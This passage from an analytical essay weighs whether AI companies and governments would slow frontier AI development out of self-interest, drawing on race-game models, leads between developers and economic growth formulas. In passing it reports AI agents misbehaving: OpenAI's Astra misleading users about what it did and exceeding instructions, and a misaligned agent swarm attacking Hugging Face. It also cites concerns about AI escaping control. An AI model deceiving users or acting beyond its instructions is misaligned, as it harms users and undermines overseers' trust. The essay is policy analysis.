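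Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months is harder to explain. A company that cared only about revenue would wait that long only if it expected a very large loss from releasing the model early. Anthropic might have expected one, given how much a major cyberattack using its product could cost, but it hasn't published a calculation that would let anyone judge.

Delay is expensive for Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download trail the best commercial ones by about four months. A six-week delay uses up more than a third of that lead.

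Anthropic was not in danger of running out of money, because it had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### Conviction

The simplest alternative explanation is that company leaders sincerely fear the technology and will accept losses to make it safer. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The delays that came before any accident support his claim. The hold on new releases until Anthropic can detect misuse better also supports it, because much of the harm from misuse falls on strangers.

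In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is less enthusiastic about Anthropic's record. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances force it to. He reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI, and he concludes that it won't slow frontier AI development on its own.

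Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who sincerely holds these views could still pause for only a few weeks, so the short delays are not evidence that the concern for safety was insincere.

Recruits who care about safety can also make caution profitable. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If skilled engineers avoid reckless employers, even a chief executive who is indifferent to safety has a reason to be careful. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices just to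 fit in, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

A company may also benefit from a reputation for caution. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that withholding a model from the public served Anthropic's "safety first" image and prevented independent experts from checking its claims.

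### Politicians and lawsuits

The pauses also coincided with political pressure. In August, as OpenAI was slowing Astra, American lawmakers responded to the incidents with proposals such as an "AI Kill Switch Act" (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls*). OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Amodei's November essay came less than a month after midterm elections in which, according to CyberScoop, voters turned against AI and Silicon Valley's influence.

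The dates are only weak evidence. The Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. Amodei asked for stricter laws in his essay, which suggests he wasn't trying to avoid regulation, though a company may prefer rules it helped design.

If companies did pause to avoid new laws, they were still acting out of self-interest, because regulation can cost them money. But this restraint depends on governments being willing to regulate. A company could speed up again once politicians lost interest, even if its models were as dangerous as before.

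Lawsuits may have had a similar effect. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company that has paused for safety work can tell a court that it took care. Lawsuits are not among the reasons in the table, but a company's lawyers would probably advise against giving that reason publicly.

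### The sale of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion. A serious accident in the weeks before could have ruined the sale, so the company had an unusually strong reason to be careful. It also warned in its prospectus that an incident at any frontier AI company could damage its business, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

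But a company selling shares also wants to look fast. Anthropic launched its new Fable and Mythos models ten days before trading began, and its prospectus listed the effect of safety measures on its progress among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches observes that the pretraining delay appeared as a risk before the sale and as a sign of leadership afterwards. The essay may therefore have served to improve Anthropic's image, but the delay continued after the company had the investors' money.

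Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is very weak evidence that investors reward caution. An event study, such as Jarrell and Peltzman's, works only when the announcement is news, and investors had known about the postponed training for a month. According to Tech Trenches, index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes.

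A coming share sale is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decisions to pause training twice and cancel a model. After those decisions, Yeni Şafak reported that the company planned to delay its listing until 2027.

### Models that did not work well enough

A company may call a decision a safety measure when it would have made the same decision for commercial reasons. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example. An agent that misleads its users about what it has done, or exceeds their instructions, is both dangerous and a bad product. Customers would have complained or left, and OpenAI had a better-behaved model to sell them in the meantime.

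The hold on Anthropic's new releases is different, because ordinary concern for product quality would not lead a company to delay a model over weak safeguards against misuse. Someone who wants to use a model for cyberattacks will not complain that its safeguards are too weak, and most of the victims are not Anthropic's customers. Better detection of misuse can also annoy honest customers by blocking their work, as OpenAI warned about Astra. To delay a model for this reason, a company must also fear lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity, or care about the victims.

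These motives matter most when the danger falls on people outside the market. OpenAI's cancellation of the model shows that companies will withhold AI that would disappoint their customers, as companies in any competitive industry probably would. It is weak evidence of what they would do with a model that served its customers well but put everyone else at risk.

### How far Anthropic goes without its rivals

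Anthropic has set itself a shorter wait than Amodei wants Congress to impose on all frontier companies, though the two rules are only roughly comparable. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it in research on more capable models, except for safety work. Amodei's proposal would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in this way.

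Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to require. The rules differ, since the legal wait would apply only to larger advances and Anthropic calls its own version an experiment. But Anthropic considers 60 days necessary and waits 14, so it is probably holding back less than it would if its rivals had to wait too.

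## Would a state slow down alone?

A government can make every company in its territory wait, so no domestic rival gains from the delay. It also has more reason than the companies to delay, because much of the harm they would do to other people would fall on its own citizens.

In the running example, a company that bears 10% of the $200 billion of damage does not wait, because delay costs it $2 billion and lowers the chance of failure by only four percentage points. If 60% of the damage would fall within its home country, the delay saves that country an expected $4.8 billion. That exceeds the company's cost by $2.8 billion, so the government should impose the delay unless domestic customers would lose more than that by getting the product late. But harm to foreigners is still an externality. A small country whose developer sells worldwide might bear only 5% of the damage, so it would let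 the company go ahead.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024), whose MIT research group works on AI safety, argues that countries should set safety standards for AI to protect themselves, as nearly all of them already do for drugs and aircraft. Under his proposal, companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, but would have to hold back AGI until they could show that it was safe, as drug companies must with a new drug.

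In a reply to a reader, Tegmark went further and argued that the United States and China would each abstain from uncontrollable AGI without an agreement, because neither government wants one of its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. Both would then want other countries to abstain too, which would lead them to coordinate. In his view, this has not happened yet because leaders do not understand that nobody would win the race.

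The comparison with drugs leaves out the danger from abroad. Americans lose little if China approves a bad drug, but an uncontrollable AGI built in China could harm them as much as one built at home. Another reader therefore thought that each government would pause only if it could confirm that the other had paused. A third objected that a government certain that AGI would destroy it has no reason to build one, whatever its rival does. Either reader could be right, depending on how likely the disaster is.

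### When racing harms the country that races

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) compares three games in which each of two players either builds or holds back. In an arms race, building weapons costs 1, and if only one player has them, that player takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. In a "suicide race", both players lose 10 if either of them builds. In a "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the payoffs are those of the arms race. The table gives the payoffs to one player.

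| Game | Both hold back | It builds alone | Its rival builds alone | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 | Build |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 | Hold back |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Do what the rival does |

Grace chose a 50% chance of disaster as an illustration. Under her payoffs, a country should build regardless of what its rival does if the chance is below 45%, and hold back regardless if it is above 90%. Between those thresholds, it should do what its rival does. If the loss from a disaster is 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to about 8% but the upper one stays at 90%. A worse disaster therefore makes a country more willing to hold back if its rival does too, but not more willing to hold back alone.

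In this game, then, Tegmark's claim that each country would abstain whatever the others do holds only if disaster is nearly certain. He may well believe it is, since he considers it highly unlikely that anyone will learn to control AGI in time. But a government that puts the chance of disaster at 20% would still race if its rival did.

Grace also describes a model in which going slowly can be in a country's interest even against such a rival. Each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed. A country that puts everything into safety gives up a 50% chance of coming first, but its work makes the rival's AI half as safe as full safety work would make it. Grace finds that the country should still go as slowly as possible.

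A simplified calculation, which counts a good outcome as 1 and every bad outcome as 0, shows why. If both sides race, the result is worth about 0.86 whoever wins. If one side works only on safety, the rival wins, and its AI has a 50% chance of being fully safe. Grace gives the rival a 5% chance of spoiling the future even with a safe AI, so the result is worth 0.95 if the AI is fully safe and 0.86 if it isn't, or about 0.9 on average.

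This works only because a rival's victory is almost as good as the country's own. If the rival's success were worth half as much, racing would be worth about 0.65 and safety work about 0.45. Governments may see losing as even worse than that. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a race in which states consider the loss of sovereignty worse than mutual destruction, so the threat of destruction no longer deters them.

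In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace wrote that whether going fast is worthwhile depends on how much extra time improves safety, how far one side's safety work protects everyone, how bad it is to come second, how much the danger grows when others speed up, and how they respond. She added that the AI itself may win an AI race.

Officials who talk about an arms race seldom work through these questions. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines several cities racing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can see its neighbours pulling in horses without learning whether that is wise. The analogy shows why the rush to build AI does not prove that rushing is in each country's interest. But a country that holds back may still be harmed by AI built elsewhere, whereas a city that leaves its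 horse outside is safe from any soldiers in it.

Grace points out that countries have often held back valuable technologies. Few scientists anywhere try to clone people or alter their genes, although she thinks a country might become more competitive by doing so and knows of no explicit agreement against it. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. However, a country would wait a generation for any advantage from genetically altered children, whereas AI could give it an advantage within months, so it would be much more tempted to go ahead with AI while others hold back.

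### Three objections to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. For the sake of argument, they accept much of what supporters of racing believe, including that AGI may come soon and that whoever controls it may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

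Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first objection is that AGI brings several independent dangers, and racing makes all of them worse. The AI could escape control. Its owner could use it to seize power, or a rival could start a war to prevent that. Repeated disruption could cause institutions to collapse, and people could gradually hand over power to AI systems that each follow instructions. Better alignment would remove only the danger of AI escaping control. They also fear that AI able to locate submarines and missiles would make a first strike more tempting, so nuclear powers would react faster to ambiguous warnings.

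They also object that managing many of these dangers requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to create however good AI becomes. A race leaves less time for this work and encourages secrecy, so the public has less information to judge what companies and governments are doing.

The remaining objection from supporters of speed is that safety researchers need advanced models to learn how to align them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of this research tests whether a model is too dangerous, and such tests are of little use to a developer that cannot stop. Doubling the speed of development also halves the time researchers have to work with each generation of models.

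They then question whether a lead in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. The country may need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before then. They show how these arguments change the payoffs and stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Outcome for one country | As supporters of racing see it | After the objections | With the gains from cooperation |
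|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the gains from cooperation are left out, racing is still never worse for a country than holding back. The two are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races. The country has a clear reason to hold back only when cooperation makes mutual restraint more valuable. *Against racing to AGI* therefore makes a stronger case for seeking cooperation than for slowing down alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

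Their best argument for acting alone is that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Take the middle column's numbers literally, and suppose the rival holds back 80% of the time when the country does but only 40% of the time when the country races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 1.8. In 2025 they did not yet see a full race to AGI, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and companies were releasing many models openly. A country that started racing then might have caused the race it feared.

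A state could also slow its rival by threatening it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states sabotage any foreign project that comes too close to superintelligence, so that fear of sabotage holds everyone back. States would then slow down out of self-interest, without an agreement. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the slowdown to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large, visible data centres. A threat to bomb a data centre could also start a war.

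### Does a pause waste the leader's advantage?

Carl Shulman accepts that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from building AI that would overthrow them. But in the 2025 discussion of Sharpe's essay, he opposed a pause by the United States alone. He argued that a country that is well ahead can stop for safety work when AGI is close without losing its lead. If it pauses early, its rivals catch up, and it may be unable to stop later, when stopping would do the most good.

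Suppose the United States leads China by 12 months and plans to spend the whole lead on safety work just before AGI. If it pauses for six months now while China keeps its normal pace, it will have only six months left for that work. *How to think about slowing AI* applies this reasoning to companies. If a careful leading company slows down too early, it becomes irrelevant, and less careful companies build the critical systems. Even a joint slowdown by all the leading companies can be harmful if it uses up their lead too soon.

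Shulman compares a pause by one country with nuclear disarmament. He supports agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals, but he would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. A country can safely make a small reduction as a gesture of good faith because it still has enough weapons to deter an attack. Giving up a lead in AI would be a much bigger sacrifice. He also thinks a government would have to be far more convinced of the danger to restrain its companies if it had a foreign rival than if it had none. He therefore thinks campaigners should ask for an international agreement and avoid intermediate goals that would make matters much worse if the agreement never came.

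Another argument for speed is that a slowdown would extend the period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from this long period, in which states may misjudge each other. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that developers are already cutting corners and that unrestrained competition could end in an accident, misuse or war. Kreps's concern is a reason for states to watch each other more closely, which would reduce the uncertainty without speeding up development.

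Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, disagreed with Shulman. She argued that developers in other countries imitate American research, so a US pause would slow them too, because they would have to make the next discoveries themselves. Shulman saw some truth in this but expected other countries to catch up anyway, with most of the slowdown coming early, when it matters less. Another participant suggested that China might pause too once it had less reason to hurry, or might gain such a large lead that it had more time for safety than anyone had before. Shulman thought both outcomes possible but unlikely.

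#### What would settle the disagreement

Let *x* be the follower's speed during the leader's pause, as a share of its normal speed. A six-month pause then shortens the leader's lead by 6*x* months. If the leader would otherwise save its lead for safety work near AGI, pausing now reduces risk only if a month of safety work now is worth more than *x* times a month later. If a month now is worth half as much as a month later, for example, the pause increases risk if the follower continues at 80% of its normal speed, but reduces it if the follower slows to 30%.

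Shulman's argument also depends on the leader stopping later. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, saving the lead is worth half as much. In the example, even a follower moving at 80% of its normal speed would then give the leader no reason to avoid pausing now.

Researchers could estimate *x* by tracking how fast Chinese models improve when American companies stop releasing new ones. The closest evidence so far is from Anthropic, which held back Mythos for four months and, Amodei thought, lost much of its lead as a result. This suggests that rivals can advance without a new model to copy, as Shulman expects. But those rivals could still learn from every other American company, and a national pause would leave them much less to learn from. A company that withholds a model but keeps training may also leak ideas through its staff and publications.

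Researchers could also, in principle, measure the value of early safety work by testing whether methods developed on today's models keep working on much stronger ones. If they do, an early pause is useful. If they fail and researchers have to start again, Shulman is right to save the time for later.

A country may also lose its lead before it uses it to slow down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, although the United States did not pause. This is consistent with Elmore's view that followers learn from the leader. It also weakens Shulman's case for saving the lead, since a country cannot use a year's lead near AGI if its rivals have already caught up.

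### What governments have done

Abiri, a law professor, thinks many governments have accepted what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In 2025 President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, which did not become law. Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation by making the law more predictable. If he is right, a country can adopt safety rules on its own without falling behind, but those rules would not slow AI much.

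Trump has not changed course since then, despite the incidents of 2026. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). This makes it harder to believe that the United States is saving its lead for a later pause.

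The White House accord of that month is a safety measure, but it doesn't limit how fast companies deploy AI. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (2026), but no court can enforce it. Trump then chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Because the accord's promises are voluntary, Clayton could embarrass a company that broke them but could not make it delay a release.

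Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue about superintelligence. The two governments planned to hold the next exchange by November. The channel could stop an AI accident from turning into a military crisis, but neither government agreed to limit its own AI. A dialogue between rivals is a step towards coordination, so it is weak evidence of what either would do alone.

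European governments were also reluctant to add limits. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gave companies more time to comply, so it probably sped up deployment if it had any effect on the pace. The same law did ban AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The British government listed no bill on the most advanced AI in its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law.

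China has restricted some AI on its own. Its rules on AI services that imitate people took effect in July 2026. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing such products. The rules slowed the deployment of one kind of product but do not stop Chinese companies from training more powerful models.

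China's rules and the European bans fit the self-interest argument, because the people at risk live in the country that makes the rule. They are also easy for one state to adopt alone, because a country gives up little economic or military power when it bans fake intimate images or restricts AI companions. It could lose a great deal of both if it limited its most capable models.

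## How large a slowdown could self-interest produce?

A slowdown can delay the building of more advanced AI systems, or it can delay the use of existing ones in hospitals, banks and factories. Self-interest can slow use much more than building, because one developer that refuses to wait can build a more advanced system than any that exists, whereas one reckless hospital doesn't force others to change how they work.

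### How long one developer can hold back the frontier

If a leader four months ahead of its nearest rival stops for 12 months and the rival keeps its normal speed, the rival catches up after four months and then moves ahead. The pause delays the most advanced AI by only four months, and the leader is eight months behind when it starts again.

If the leader stops for three months instead, it still leads by a month when it resumes, and the frontier advances three months later than it would have. The delay therefore equals the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

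This changes if the rival depends on copying the leader, because the rival then slows down when there is nothing new to copy. The table shows the same 12-month pause with the rival moving at different speeds. It assumes the rival stays slow even after overtaking the leader.

| Rival's speed during the pause | Rival's position when the leader resumes | Delay of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 months ahead | 4 months |
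| Three quarters of normal | 5 months ahead | 7 months |
| Half of normal | 2 months ahead | 10 months |
| A third of normal | Level | 12 months |

Nobody has measured this dependence well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. This suggests he thinks copying makes a difference. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. That fits the idea that Chinese developers follow American ones, but American export controls, which limit the chips Chinese developers can buy, could also explain it.

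The frontier also stands still for longer if several developers stop. The delay then depends on how far the best of them is ahead of the best developer that continues.

### How large the leads are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for about a year after March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI could therefore have delayed the frontier by up to a year in March 2023, while a typical leader since then could have delayed it by less than two months.

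The seven-week figure may be too low, because a model also loses first place when its own maker releases a better one. The index also misses models that companies keep to themselves, such as Anthropic's Mythos in early 2026, so the real leader may be further ahead than the published scores suggest.

Users see little difference between the leading companies' models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes between different models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic ranked first and OpenAI fourth, 22 points behind, which means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time.

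The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is larger. In May 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months on average since January, or 8 points on its index. But the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, so 8 points would take about seven months, not four. *How far behind are open models* concludes from a comparison with private tests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would also make it seven or eight months. In cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

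| Who stops | Who carries on | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | The other leading companies | About 7 weeks |
| All developers of closed models | Developers of open-weight models | 4 months, perhaps 7 or 8 |
| All American developers | Chinese developers | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |

If every American developer stopped and Chinese developers kept their normal speed, frontier AI progress would be delayed by about seven months. Even this delay would require many companies to be cautious at once.

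### The least cautious developer sets the date

Developers differ in how soon they can build a dangerous system and in how long they would wait before deploying it. In this invented example, all times are in months from today.

| Developer | Has the system after | Then waits | Deploys after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The first deployment comes after five months. It would still come after five months if the leader doubled its wait to 24 months, but it would come after ten if the third developer waited six months instead of one. Extra caution therefore helps most at the least cautious company, which is probably also the hardest to persuade.

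Anthropic uses this reasoning in its safety policy. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that this was the company's main justification for dropping its promise to pause. The argument is sound about when unsafe AI would be deployed. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and every developer except the least careful one can use it.

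Companies copy some of each other's precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But adopting a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than going a year without releasing a new model, so the spread of these frameworks is weak evidence that rivals would copy a long pause.

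A reckless company matters only once it can build the system, and building it gets cheaper every year. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better software halves the computing needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, at least in computer vision, and that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. If both trends held, a system that cost $1 billion to train would cost roughly $30 million to $90 million three years later. Many more developers could afford that, and the delay would continue only if all of them were cautious.

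### How distrust holds back the wider economy

A firm that doesn't trust AI with a task leaves the task to people. Erdil and Besiroglu offer a simple way to calculate how much this matters. Output in their model depends on many different tasks. A fraction *f* of them stays with people, and AI does the rest so cheaply that they no longer limit production. The number ρ (rho) measures how badly tasks substitute for each other. It is negative if the economy needs all of them, and the further it is below zero, the less a surplus in one task makes up for a shortage in another. Automation then multiplies output by

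*f* to the power (1 − ρ)/ρ.

This formula combines two effects. The automated tasks stop being a bottleneck, which multiplies output by *f* to the power 1/ρ. The people and equipment that used to do them also move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/*f*.

If *f* is 0.1 and ρ is −1, the end of the bottleneck and the move of workers and equipment each raise output tenfold, for a 100-fold increase in total. If *f* is 0.25 and ρ is −2, the first effect only doubles output and the second quadruples it, for an eightfold increase. Studies of how well capital substitutes for labour in the United States imply a ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14, so −1 is already fairly pessimistic and −2 is outside the range. However, these studies are only indirect evidence of how well one task substitutes for another.

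| Share of tasks left to people | Growth in output if ρ is −1 | Growth in output if ρ is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 8-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 5% | 400-fold | 89-fold |

Most of the gain from AI comes from the last tasks it takes over. If ρ is −1 and firms trust AI with 75% of tasks instead of 90%, output grows 16-fold instead of 100-fold. So firms' distrust of AI on a fairly small part of the economy's work can prevent most of the growth AI could add.

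#### How fast the growth would be

At 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, output takes about 18 years to grow 100-fold and about 8 years to grow eightfold. If firms take longer than this to hand over the tasks, average growth stays below the threshold. A 100-fold increase over 40 years is 12% a year, and an eightfold increase over 20 years is 11%. Both rates are several times the roughly 3% people are used to, so a slowdown could prevent explosive growth and still leave the economy changing faster than it ever has.

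Growth would also be much faster than average in the final years. Suppose ρ is −1 and firms automate two percentage points of all tasks every year, which takes 45 years to bring *f* down to 0.1. Output grows by only 4% in the first year but by 44% in the last, and growth is above 30% in each of the final three years. To stay below the threshold throughout, firms would have to slow down as they reached the last tasks. They might well do so, since they would probably wait until the end to automate the tasks they considered most dangerous.

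Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the formula assumes AI supplies practically unlimited work on the automated tasks. If AI added only nine times the previous input, output could not grow more than tenfold even with every task automated. They estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so a shortage of chips could slow growth even if everyone trusted AI completely.

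The formula also treats a task as either automated or not, but people who distrust an AI often let it do the work and then check it. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, people get through five times as much of the remaining work, and the eightfold increase becomes 40-fold. Distrust therefore limits the increase much less when a quick check is enough to address it.

### Would distrust prevent explosive growth?

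Erdil and Besiroglu thought it "unlikely" that alignment difficulties would block explosive growth, by which they meant a probability of 10% to 33%. They thought distrust of AI would probably block it if people kept a quarter of tasks and tasks substituted poorly for each other (ρ of about −2), but they considered both values unfavourable. They accepted that poor alignment makes it less far-fetched that people would keep a quarter of tasks. They also warned against treating alignment, regulation and other obstacles as independent, because several become serious together if tasks substitute poorly.

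A chance of up to one in three that mistrust would keep such valuable technology from transforming the economy is considerable. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, since nobody knows what *f* will be.

Erdil and Besiroglu left open whether early failures would make it unprofitable to deploy otherwise capable AI. They thought the evidence was too weak to assume, as many people do, that a misaligned system would behave well until it was powerful. If it did, companies would see no reason to hold it back. The incidents of 2026 partly support their doubt, because agents misbehaved visibly while the damage was still small. But developers responded with short pauses and kept selling their existing models.

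Later writers disagree mostly about speed, and adoption surveys can't settle this because they don't measure *f*. If AI takes decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, growth will stay well below 30% for a long time. If AI companies automate their own research much sooner, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, *f* can stay high in medicine and law while falling quickly in AI research, and better AI then arrives whether or not hospitals want it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors.

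### Why a self-interested slowdown ends

A company that holds back an unsafe system gives up revenue every month, which is a strong reason to make the system safe. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion a year if customers trusted it, and ordinary safety work would take three years to make it trustworthy. If another $5 billion of research would cut this to one year, the company would spend $5 billion to earn an extra $20 billion. The slowdown therefore lasts only until the system is made safe, and the companies with the most valuable systems have the most reason to shorten it.

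Some safety policies rely on this effect. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR to develop such policies in 2023, writes in an essay also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal of the policies was to make companies work urgently on precautions. On this view, a company that has said it isn't safe to train a more capable model without certain protections will try very hard to have them ready in time, and the policy succeeds if the company never has to pause.

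Rivals shorten the slowdown further because the first company to find a repair can deploy. If five companies search independently, and each needs 12 months on average and has the same chance of succeeding each month, the first success comes after about two and a half months on average. It takes longer if they all try the same ideas. The first company to succeed can keep its repair secret to gain a lead, or publish it and end the slowdown for everyone.

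A long slowdown is possible if nobody finds a fix, the case Erdil and Besiroglu had in mind. Even then, companies would look for ways around the problem, such as selling the system only for work that people can check. Distrust can also outlast its cause if it leads to strict rules, as it did with nuclear power, but such a slowdown depends on governments as well as self-interest.

#### When it ends too early or never starts

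Companies won't delay deployment to fix a fault they haven't noticed. If the fault appears only after deployment, the slowdown starts only after the damage is done. Amodei worries that 6 to 12 months after September 2026, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July breach was a warning that did little damage by comparison, but a similar fault that stays hidden for another year might do far more before anyone notices it.

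A repair may also seem sufficient when it isn't. For example, a company might be able to stop a model's visible misbehaviour in three months but need 18 to remove the cause, and be unable to tell from its tests which it has done. If it is losing $10 billion a year, it will deploy after three months and believe that the system is safe. Competition makes this more likely, because the quickest repair is often the most superficial.

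Self-interest gives a company less reason to delay a model or fix it when the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. If a model sometimes deletes its users' files and also helps criminals attack strangers, customers will pay for a version that doesn't delete their files. The company can end its pause once it has that version, even though the model still helps criminals as much as before.

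### The "extra year or two"

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to improve alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He therefore wants the delay now, in the development of frontier models. Slow adoption, such as hospitals taking ten years to start using AI, does little to delay that development.

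Self-interest would provide much less time than this at the frontier. A typical leading developer could delay the frontier by about seven weeks, and all the American developers together could delay it by about seven months. Only the largest gap on Epoch's record between the United States and China, 14 months, would give researchers more than a year. Amodei doesn't rely on companies acting alone either, and says that coordinated pacing would provide the time while letting developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead.

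Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, which adds much less delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself in earnest, so the waits would total 84 days.

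Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. Six of them would add up to at most 12 to 18 months of delay, since researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Still, on Häggström's assumption, the proposed law could provide the year that Amodei asks for, while Anthropic's voluntary rule would provide less than three months, and even less if a rival overtook the company during the wait.
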